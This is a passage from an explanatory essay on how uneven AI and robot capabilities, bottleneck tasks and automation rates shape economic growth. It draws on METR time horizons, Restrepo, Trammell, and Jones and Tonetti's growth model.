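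The name "Claudiness" comes from a smaller pattern in the data, in which several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were unusually good at operating software but unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently did not carry over to everything else. This is only weak evidence for the contingent view, because the pattern was barely distinguishable from noise. Developers' spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if general ability were enough.

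Gaps could close quickly even in a contingent world, because developers can work on many at once and the scarcest human tasks pay best. But someone has to pay for each improvement, so tasks with small markets might not be automated for a long time.

### Gaps within computer work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI progress in different kinds of work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

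AI's horizons for using a computer were doubling about as often as its horizons for software. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use is less than two years behind. The table shows how long a lagging skill needs to reach the leading skill's present level, for three doubling times.

| Gap in time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
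|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 50 times | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold gap would close in a little over three years at the fastest rate in the table, so differences in the speed of progress matter more than differences in the current level. The 20-month column uses the rate METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving software, the slowest-improving domain it examined. METR had few examples of skills with short horizons and said it did not know whether such skills would catch up or stagnate.

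Vision is the clearest remaining weakness in computer work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

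A firm may be able to cover some of one model's blind spots with another model, but models often share the same ones. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), different models led in different visual skills, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest overall, came first outright in only 11 of 21. But before the researchers added Astra, all eight models had failed on every attempt for 16 percent of the 2,876 questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that when at least five models failed the same intuitive visual puzzle, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason, such as misjudging whether an object would fit through a gap.

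Test designers choose questions that current models get wrong, so a new benchmark always seems to reveal a gap. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, shows how quickly such a gap can close. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent on it, and the designers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model tested, but they have since crossed that sentence out.

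Whole projects are harder for AI than test questions because they seldom come with clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks do. METR also compares AI with people who are new to the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do what would take a new freelancer a day, which may take an experienced employee much less time.

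The price of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On a benchmark of real freelance programming projects, METR found no significant link between a project's price and the success of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. This is a reason not to assume that AI will automate cheap work first and leave expensive work to people.

### Moravec's paradox and physical work

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play board games and solve intelligence tests like an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find reasoning hard even though it may take less computation.

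Moravec's paradox describes AI in 2026 fairly well, since models that prove famous theorems still miscount objects in a picture. But it does not imply that AI must master physical skills last. Language models learned from trillions of words on the internet, and no similar data exists for the forces and movements of human hands. If the lack of data is the main obstacle, companies can pay to collect more.

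Robots have learned some physical tasks much sooner than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges admits he wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter by sight, though he had thought both tasks would require a sense of force. A person operated the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings.

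General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent, although much depends on how they are connected to the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have trained to move the robot. Newer models are much better at adjusting their strategies and turning what they see into suitable actions, but they still cannot control a humanoid robot without such a controller.

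This suggests that some general ability carries over to physical work. A language model can plan how to clear a table, but the robot needs separate training to grip a wet glass. *Robot-Use Agents* describes two practical limits. Language models respond slowly between commands, and they may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could injure someone. The paper expects both problems to be solvable.

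Even if AI mastered computer work and physical work on the same day, automation would lag in physical work for some time because robots would have to be built. A firm could use existing computers to run thousands of copies of an AI that reviews contracts, but an AI that rewires houses would need a robot for each house being rewired at the same time. How much this delay would slow growth depends on whether growth requires the physical tasks.

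### When each task needs its own data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which AI learns each task from data that businesses produce as they work. They combine tasks with the CES formula and, like Jones and Tonetti, let machines fully replace people within a task:

output of a task = ψ_L × labour + ψ_K × capital

Here ψ_L is the productivity of labour, which is the same for every task. ψ_K is the productivity of machines, which grows with the data available for a given task. A firm uses labour or machines, whichever costs less per unit of output. Workers generate data as they work, and this data makes machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks.

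Whether machines eventually do every task depends on σ and on η, which measures how strongly extra data raises machines' productivity. If data on one task doesn't help with any other and σ is at most 1/η, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. A low σ usually limits the effect of automation, but here it helps automation spread. When tasks are complements, more of the tasks machines are already good at can't replace the others, so the economy keeps producing those others and collecting data on them. If σ is above 1/η, capital may instead concentrate in the tasks with the most data, and people keep the rest.

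Data from one task can also help AI with others. Recordings of legal research, for example, might improve an AI's work on tax questions. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever the values of σ and η. Spillovers are one reason AI's success at different tasks might be correlated.

Progress can still be very uneven along the way. In one version of the model, a core of closely related tasks produces data that mostly improves AI at those tasks and helps little with others. Machines then take over the core quickly while people still do most of the other work. Computer work and physical work could easily follow this pattern, with computer work as the core.

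Without investment in new capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power law, which is much slower than a steady percentage decline. Suppose people do half of all tasks in year 10. If their share falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the year, they do 25 percent in year 20 and 5 percent in year 100. If it instead halves every ten years, they also do 25 percent in year 20 but only 0.1 percent in year 100. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because human labor costs less.

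This result is not a forecast of slow growth. When Farboodi and colleagues allow the economy to invest in more capital, the same model produces explosive growth while wages stagnate. The model also treats data as a by-product of ordinary work, but developers can produce it on purpose by building simulated offices or paying people to operate robots.

The cost of training robots to do the remaining tasks depends mainly on how well they can apply what they learn in one setting to another. GPT-4 classified about 7,000 O*NET tasks, most of them physical, as ones where language models could save little or no time. If a robot needed 500 five-minute demonstrations for each task, a rough calculation suggests that recording them all would take about 290,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 150 people, which would be cheap. But "repair plumbing" covers thousands of different pipes, tools and cramped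 spaces. If each task needed separate demonstrations in 1,000 settings, recording them would take a year's work for roughly 150,000 people.

### Test results that would favour each view

| What to measure | If the gaps close together | If they close one by one |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar kind of test that developers have not trained for | New models improve on it about as fast as on familiar tests | Scores barely move until developers work on it |
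| Time horizons for the weakest skills | They double as often as in software, or more often | They double much less often |
| Every task in a job, given to the same AI | AI completes far more whole jobs than independent failures would allow | It completes about as many as independent failures would allow |
| Demonstrations a robot needs for a new task | The number falls as robots learn more tasks | The number stays in the hundreds |

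Epoch AI suggests the first of these tests but points out a difficulty, which is that outsiders do not know what developers have trained their models on. The third is the most direct. If AI succeeds at a share p of tasks and fully covers a share J of jobs with n tasks each, a simple estimate of the correlation is

(J − pⁿ)/(p − pⁿ)

With 20 tasks and a success rate of 95 percent, finding that AI could do 60 percent of jobs from start to finish would imply a correlation of about 0.4. Researchers would have to repeat each task several times to separate lasting gaps from occasional mistakes, and include the physical parts of jobs, which the MIT study left out.

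Until someone runs such a test, it is best to model computer work and physical work as two groups, with a high correlation within computer work and a lower one between the groups. For computer work, it is reasonable to assume that most of the remaining gaps close two to four years after AI masters the typical task, in line with the fastest column of the horizon table. For physical work, 5 to 15 years is a better starting range. It would be closer to 5 years if skills learned in one setting carry over well to others, and closer to 15 if progress stays about as slow as it was for Tesla's cars. Both ranges are judgements, and they cover only what AI can do, not how long firms take to use it.

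## Which remaining human tasks growth depends on

The effect on growth depends on which tasks only people can do. If repairing power lines is one of them, a shortage of repairers holds back every business that uses electricity. A shortage of calligraphers to letter wedding invitations would hold back almost nothing.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025) defines this difference formally in *We Won't be Missed*. Work is a bottleneck if total output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay below some ceiling.

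Power line repair is a bottleneck because a growing economy needs ever more of it. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Hand-lettered invitations are supplementary because the economy could keep growing even if calligraphers never produced more of them. Their price would eventually stop rising because couples would switch to printed ones. Restrepo also classes crafts, hospitality and customer support as supplementary, but notes that the boundary depends on what people will want in future.

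This meaning of "bottleneck" is broader than in the law firm example, where review capped the number of contracts. Restrepo also counts a task as a bottleneck if output can keep growing without more of it but the task's price rises forever. In the CES formula, this is true of every task at any finite σ, even above 1. A task is therefore supplementary only if there is a price at which buyers would do without it, however rich they become.

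### Once machines can do every bottleneck task

Restrepo assumes that developers learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that machines use.

Machines then end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. Suppose machines grow all the food and people repair all the power lines. Food becomes more plentiful but repairs do not, so the price of a repair rises until it exceeds the cost of having a machine do it. Firms then move some computing power from food to repairs. Supplementary work may stay with people forever, because its price may never rise that far.

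In the long run, total output is

Y = A × (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …) + N

Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from one unit of it. H₁ is the number of workers with a particular skill, and c₁ is the computing power needed to replace one of them at the most demanding task they can do. N is the contribution of workers who are most useful doing supplementary work that machines don't do. Output is now the sum of what people and machines contribute, so it grows as fast as computing power even if the workforce never grows.

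Wages stop growing. If replacing an electrician for an hour takes computing power that could produce $50 of output elsewhere, no firm will pay an electrician more than $50 an hour, even in an economy a thousand times larger. People in supplementary jobs also earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. If replacing all workers would take as much computing power as the economy has, and labour therefore earns half of all income, its share falls to 0.1 percent after computing power doubles ten times.

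Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the change by asking whether anyone would miss workers who stayed at home. Losing half of all workers cuts output by about a third in an economy where σ is 1 and labour earns 60 percent of income. The same loss cuts output by only 0.05 percent in Restrepo's later economy, where labour earns 0.1 percent of income.

The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise along the way. If the right algorithms are missing, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers with the last skill that machines lack may earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as machines can do the same work.

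Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they would be without automation. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. He acknowledges that this fails if the zone needs land or other scarce resources that AI businesses also want. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that AGI would act like a huge increase in the number of workers, which pushes wages down when other inputs do not keep up. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, add that today's economy is already partly automated, so full automation could leave workers worse off than they are now even if they earned more than in an economy with no automation.

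### If machines can never do one physical task

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, keeps most of Restrepo's model but supposes that machines can never do at least one essential physical task. If σ between cognitive and physical work is 1, output grows at

(1 − β)·g_Q + β·(g_L + g_A)

where β is physical work's share of income, g_Q is the growth rate of computing power, g_L that of the workforce and g_A that of workers' productivity. Labour keeps the share β forever instead of falling to zero.

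Growth is slower in this case, but it doesn't stop. If computing power grows at 20 percent a year, physical workers' productivity at 1 percent, and β is one half, output grows at 10.5 percent. The table shows the results from the same starting point with other values of σ.

| σ | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
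| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 14.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

Bara's objection therefore matters most when σ is below 1. Growth then falls to the rate at which physical workers become more productive, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations where people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

The weak point is the assumption that some physical task will always be impossible for machines. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction speed could be the reason, but a human body does all of these tasks on about 100 watts, so physics does not seem to prevent machines from doing them.

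If a task needs far more computing power than others, its automation is only delayed, and Restrepo's model already allows these requirements to differ between tasks. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs 10 million times as much computing power as cognitive work. Closing that gap takes about 23 doublings of computing power, which would take 81 years at Bara's growth rate of 22 percent a year, or 23 years if computing power doubles annually. Bara concludes that machines will take over physical work in 92 years, but appears to have treated an estimate of AI capacity in operations per second as operations per year. Correcting this would cut the wait to about 6 years for the half-million workers in the example, so its dates are not a useful guide.

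### Services that people want from people

Work may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, since few parents would refuse a far better doctor for their sick child just because the doctor was a machine. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that fans value the struggle and achievement of human athletes, which no amount of computing power can supply.

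Such services hold back the rest of the economy only if other production needs them. In the earlier example, where tasks worth 95 percent of costs became free and the supply of the rest stayed fixed, output could rise 20-fold with σ at 0.5. But suppose 4 of the other 5 percentage points are spent on concerts, religious services and other things that businesses don't use in production. Then only 1 of the remaining 96 points limits the output of other goods, which can rise 96-fold while the number of concerts stays the same.

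The effect on total output depends on how readily people replace these services with other goods:

| σ between human services and other goods | Services' share of spending, starting from 4% | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20 times |
| 1 | 4% | 80 times |
| 2 | 0.4% | 89 times |

In the first row, people spend most of their income on services whose supply does not grow, which lowers measured growth. In the other two rows, the economy grows fast even though the supply of these services does not. People have 96 times as many other goods in all three rows.

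This happens because statisticians calculate real GDP growth as an average of the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, and 5 percent more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose supply eventually grows by 1 percent a year. As people spend a growing share of their income on quartets, GDP growth falls towards 1 percent, even though they have as much food as before and now have music too. Coey (2025) makes a similar point about the Baumol effect, which can slow measured growth in an economy that AI has transformed.

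Unlike the Baumol effect, Trammell's mechanism works through new products, so it could slow measured growth even if machines made everything. In an example from *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025), the output of one good doubles every year, but a newer good whose output has stopped growing receives 66 of every 67 dollars spent, so GDP grows by only 1.5 percent a year.

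Economists disagree about whether people will spend a rising share of their income on human services. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects they will, because richer households already spend proportionally more on education, entertainment and eating out. Imas also cites an experiment in which being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent.

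Even a mild preference for human services could have a large effect. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, describes people whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as services, but each extra unit adds less. If L stays at 1, services take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

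Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because inventors will keep finding new things for machines to make. As incomes rose in the past, people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might instead have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation still make up only 1.1 percent of US GDP. Watching live performances also takes time that people may prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment.

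This history is good evidence about performers but weaker evidence about care and teaching, which already take a large share of spending. Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers in education, care, hospitality and similar services. However, machines have not been able to do most of this work, so the number does not show how many customers would insist on a person if machines could do it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said economists lack the data to settle this. He proposed measuring, for example, how much extra patients would pay for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and offer support if machines did everything else.

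Work that depends on personal trust can fall into either class. Factory output does not depend on priests hearing confessions. But if investors will not fund a factory until a person they trust has approved it, the factory depends on that approval. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the cost of human checking is the true limit on growth. This argument, like Frey's, assumes that machines cannot take over the checking. *What will remain for people to do* predicts that some tasks will stay with people for moral reasons. Judging court cases may be one of them. Restrepo calls judicial work supplementary, but this is doubtful because businesses need someone to settle their disputes.

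### Land, energy and minerals

Natural resources could limit growth even if machines did all the work. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek notes that land was the bottleneck for most of history, until the industrial revolution made labour the scarce input. Thompson and colleagues warn that rare earth minerals, space and energy could hold back an economy with AGI.

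Mining makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, according to Forethought. If its output stayed fixed while everything else became free, total output could rise to 83 times its starting level with σ at 0.5, but only 3 times with σ at 0.2. Including land and imported materials would lower both limits. But these supplies need not stay fixed. Farmers have learned to grow more food on less land, and energy companies have moved from coal to oil, gas and solar power. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as a natural resource or the human touch, will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

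### How to sort a task

Four questions help to decide how a remaining human task affects growth:

1. Would other production suffer if people could do no more of this work than they do today? If so, the task is a bottleneck for as long as people have to do it.
2. Could a machine do it at some cost, and would customers and the law accept that? If so, the bottleneck is temporary. It ends when the price of human work exceeds the cost of the machine and firms have built enough machines.
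3. If no other production needs it, is there a price at which buyers would give it up, however rich they were? If so, it is supplementary.
4. If they would keep paying more as they got richer, is its share of spending rising? If so, it lowers measured growth without making other goods scarcer.

| Task | What else depends on it | Would a machine be acceptable? | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
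| Repairing power lines | Nearly all production | Yes | Limits growth until machines can do it |
| Approving a factory's safety | Everything the factory makes | Only if the law and insurers agree | Limits growth while a person is required |
| Lettering invitations by hand | Nothing | Yes, if people charge too much | None |
| Singing at a concert | Nothing | Not to many fans | Lowers measured growth if its share of spending rises |

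The answers can differ between tasks in the same job. A nurse may give injections, which patients would accept from a reliable machine, and also comfort a dying patient whose family wants a person there.

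## Growth over decades as automation spreads

Making a set of tasks free raises output once, so the effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes to automate them. If tasks worth 95 percent of costs become free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs, output rises 3.6-fold. That adds 13.7 percent a year to growth if the automation takes ten years, but only 2.6 percent a year if it takes fifty. In general, a rise by a factor of M over T years adds M^(1/T) − 1 a year.

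| One-off rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 times (cognitive work free, σ = 0.3, nobody moves) | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 3.6 times (95% of costs free, σ = 0.3, nobody moves) | 13.7% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 42 times (95% of costs free, σ = 0.2, freed workers move) | 45% | 21% | 7.8% |

Growth may also be uneven. In the second row, suppose machines take over 9.5 percent of the original costs each year for ten years. Output then rises by about 4 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the fifth and 58 percent in the tenth, because the same amount is a larger share of what people still do each year. For growth to stay at 13.7 percent, machines would have to take over 26 percent of the remaining costs every year.

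### Steady growth from continuing automation

Machines have taken over task after task for 150 years while US growth stayed near 2 percent. This record is hard to reconcile with a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. The model sets σ at 1, and long-run growth is g/(1 − α), where g is ordinary technical progress and α is machines' share of income, which rises with every task they take over. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when α is one third and 4 percent when α is three quarters. Aghion and colleagues point out that both growth and machines' share of income should therefore have risen during the twentieth century, but they stayed fairly stable.

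Their own model sets σ below 1, so that two forces pull machines' share of income in opposite directions. Each newly automated task raises it. But as firms accumulate machines, the goods that machines make become cheaper, and spending shifts to what people still do. The two forces balance in the long run if machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Income per person then grows at

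x/(1 − σ)

As in the earlier limit with freed workers, people concentrate on fewer tasks, so output rises by more than 1 percent each time their share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent. If their share shrinks by 1 percent a year (x = 1 percent) and σ is 0.5, income grows by 2 percent a year. After a century, people would do 37 percent of the tasks they started with, and income would be more than seven times as high.

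Aghion and colleagues assume that x is constant and acknowledge that economists know too little to explain what determines it. Their model therefore shows that growth can stay steady as automation continues, but gives no reason to expect that it will. If AI raised x to 5 percent, growth in the example would reach 10 percent a year.

The balance also requires that people always have essential work to do. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2022), the economist Jakub Growiec analysed what happens when they don't. While machines do only some steps of a task, the people who do the other steps become more valuable and earn a growing share of income. Once machines can do every step, they compete with those people, output grows with the number of machines, and labour's share falls.

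A rising labour share does not imply that full automation is far off. At the law firm with σ at 0.5, for example, ten times as much machine drafting raises the reviewing lawyers' share of income from 50 to 91 percent. If machines can then also review, and complete ten contracts for every one the lawyers handle, the lawyers' share falls to at most about 9 percent.

### Where past growth came from

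Jones and Tonetti try to measure what Aghion and colleagues had to assume. In their model, machines can get better at a task, people can get better at it, or some other kind of progress, such as higher quality, can raise output across all tasks. A firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people:

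TFP growth = b + s × m

Here b is the baseline, which combines people's own improvement with other progress; s is machines' share of income; and m is how much faster machines improve than people. How much growth comes from automation depends on whether one counts machines' later improvements. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple, for example, contributed little in its first year but a great deal since.

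In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and an average of 35 percent of income went to machines. To separate b from m, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth of output per unit of labour, which was 2.3 percent a year after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. People concentrating on fewer tasks contributed 2.4 percentage points, calculated as x/(1 − σ) with x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3. That leaves the baseline, b, at −0.1 percent, so m must be 3.6 percent for the equation to hold.

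A baseline near zero is partly plausible. Without a computer, today's graduates are probably little better at inverting matrices or writing essays than those of 1950, and the official figures already remove the effect of more schooling. But the baseline also includes better products, and it is hard to believe they contributed nothing in 73 years. Jones and Tonetti suggest that worse allocation of resources may have cancelled out other progress, but a simpler explanation is that 1.7 percent is too high.

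The calculation also assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, since work that people find hard takes a lot of labour but may be easy for a machine. If newly automated tasks used half as much labour as the average, the results would change as if x were halved.

The same equation gives the earlier result that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 percent of later TFP growth in US business, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Machines' share of income, s, would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent.

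Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57 percent of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. These losses are smaller mainly because they built up over only 30 years.

In a Princeton webinar in February 2026, Jones and Tonetti credited automation with around half of past economic growth. This is consistent with the 87 percent figure, which is a share of a smaller total. Output per unit of labour grew by about 2.2 percent a year, partly because workers had more equipment, and automation's contribution of 1.0 percentage points is just under half of that.

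### How ChatGPT measured automation

Jones and Tonetti got the value of x from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided that the tool could apply the same rules more consistently. They first asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in an industry, such as attaching tyres or managing a car factory. Each task had to be something a person could do and had to exist both in 1950 and today.

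They then asked ChatGPT what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, which for car manufacturing ran from 1957 to 2017. They told it to use only reputable empirical sources and to leave out economists' models. They then averaged the fractions across tasks, with equal weights, to get the share that machines did in each year. For private business as a whole, this share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year.

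In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. By March they had not repeated the queries enough times to give a margin of error. A list limited to tasks that existed in 1950 may also exaggerate the speed of automation, because it leaves out newer work such as repairing computers. If people moved into such work, the share of all tasks done by people fell more slowly than 1.7 percent a year.

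### Two speeds and three endings

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. New ideas make machines better, so machines take over more tasks and output rises. Some of the extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. The simulations start in 2020. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950, and in the fast version, they improve 9.5 points a year faster, as in the computer industry.

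Each version has three possible endings:

| What happens to the last tasks | Machines' share of income | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| People's share shrinks forever but never reaches zero | Settles at about 37% | Approaches 19% a year in the slow version, explodes in the fast one |
| People keep 3% of tasks forever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |

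In the slow version, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income is about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. The 2060 figure was 19 percent in the January draft and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May, so this result has changed little between versions. The three endings, which differ in whether machines ever master the last 3 percent of tasks, are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

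In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In the May slides, growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so this means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, stopped it.

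Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes, but the truth could lie outside them. The slow version looks too low. The cost-share method, applied to measured time savings, suggested that AI could raise TFP by 3 to 6.4 percent within ten years, while in the slow simulation, income takes twenty years to rise 3 percent above trend. Both results can hold only if AI mostly replaces gains that other technologies would have brought.

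The fast version, by contrast, grows too quickly in its early years. US income per person grew by only about 2 percent a year in the early 2020s, less than half the simulated rate. If the whole economy began to follow this path in 2027, the later dates would be pushed back by roughly seven years. But the fast version is not an upper limit either, because it copies the lead of machines over people from the computer industry and leaves out that industry's much faster baseline growth. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, and up to 9 percentage points of that came from the baseline.

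### Why growth accelerates so slowly

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between output and ideas in one number, Φ (phi). Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and research spending rises with it. In the slow version, this eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas, because ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Those ideas raise output by another 0.95 percent, so Φ is 0.95. Each round adds slightly less than the one before, and growth in income per person settles at

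Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If n is 1 percent, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. In the fast version Φ is 2.06, so each round adds about twice as much as the one before and growth explodes. (Both values apply to the ending in which people's share of tasks shrinks forever.)

The 19 percent figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still below 3 percent late in this century. The figure is also very sensitive to Φ, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent and a Φ of 0.98 would give 49 percent.

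Φ can also be estimated directly from past data:

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The next table uses this shortcut and assumes that people improve by 0.5 percent a year and total output grows by 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent by introspection. For the slow version, the shortcut gives 0.98 instead of 0.95, which raises long-run growth from 19 to 41 percent.

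| Assumptions | Machines' minimum lead over people, points a year | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| σ = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 7% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 41% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.30 | Explodes |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.3% |

The row for σ = 0.2 is probably the closest to the November version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The last row is the most troubling because, if ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, past automation gives little reason to expect faster growth. Growth would fall to 1.3 percent, or rise to 3.4 percent if the larger baseline implied by the lower automation rate also comes from new ideas.

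Even when Φ is above 1, an explosion can take a very long time. It takes roughly 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. This formula gives 23 years for the fast version, but the full simulation takes nearly 40 because human tasks hold back output in the meantime. With σ at 0.5 and growth starting at 2 percent, the formula gives about 170 years.

### Has AI broken the historical pattern?

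Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti fit the model to decades of data and then assume that AI will leave its basic parameters unchanged. For instance, AI might help scientists combine earlier findings or choose better experiments, and so produce more ideas from the same research budget. If 1 percent more research spending eventually led to half a percent more ideas instead of a third of a percent, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. By the rough formula, this would still take almost 120 years. Better research matters much sooner if it also speeds up the automation of human tasks.

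The automation rate is therefore the estimate most open to challenge. The data for private business end in 2023, and those for most individual industries end in 2017, so they contain almost nothing about generative AI. Past automation also relied mainly on machines built for one purpose, while a general-purpose model can learn many tasks at once. If robots learned as broadly as language models have, the past rate would be a poor predictor of future automation.

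At the historical rate of automation, people would still do about 15 percent of tasks in 2036. To leave them with only 1 percent by then, machines would have to take over a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, about 15 times the historical rate. Anyone who expects nearly full automation within a decade needs evidence for an acceleration that large, in physical work as well as computer work.

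Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal article, that growth could accelerate to more than 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The translation's author note discloses that Anthropic approached him about a job when the article was already in proofs, and that he has been on leave from Stanford University and the National Bureau of Economic Research since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the company.

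He started the job after the January and March drafts and the May slides came out, but before the November version. The job could bias a forecast in either direction, because an AI company gains both from predictions of large benefits and from reassurance that any disruption will be gradual.

### Fast growth before full automation

Growth could be very fast for a while even if people always kept some essential tasks. The formula x/(1 − σ) shows how fast machines would have to take over the others. If σ is 0.3 and freed workers move to the tasks people still do, growth of 10 percent a year requires machines to take over about 7 percent of those tasks each year, four times the historical rate. Growth of 30 percent requires about 17 percent. If workers could not move, even 10 percent growth would require machines to take over about a fifth of those tasks each year.

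A period of explosive growth has to end if some tasks stay with people forever, but a decade or two of it could still transform the economy. In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model with 3 percent of tasks permanently human, growth accelerates and then falls back to 0.5 percent. By then, income would be many times higher than today.

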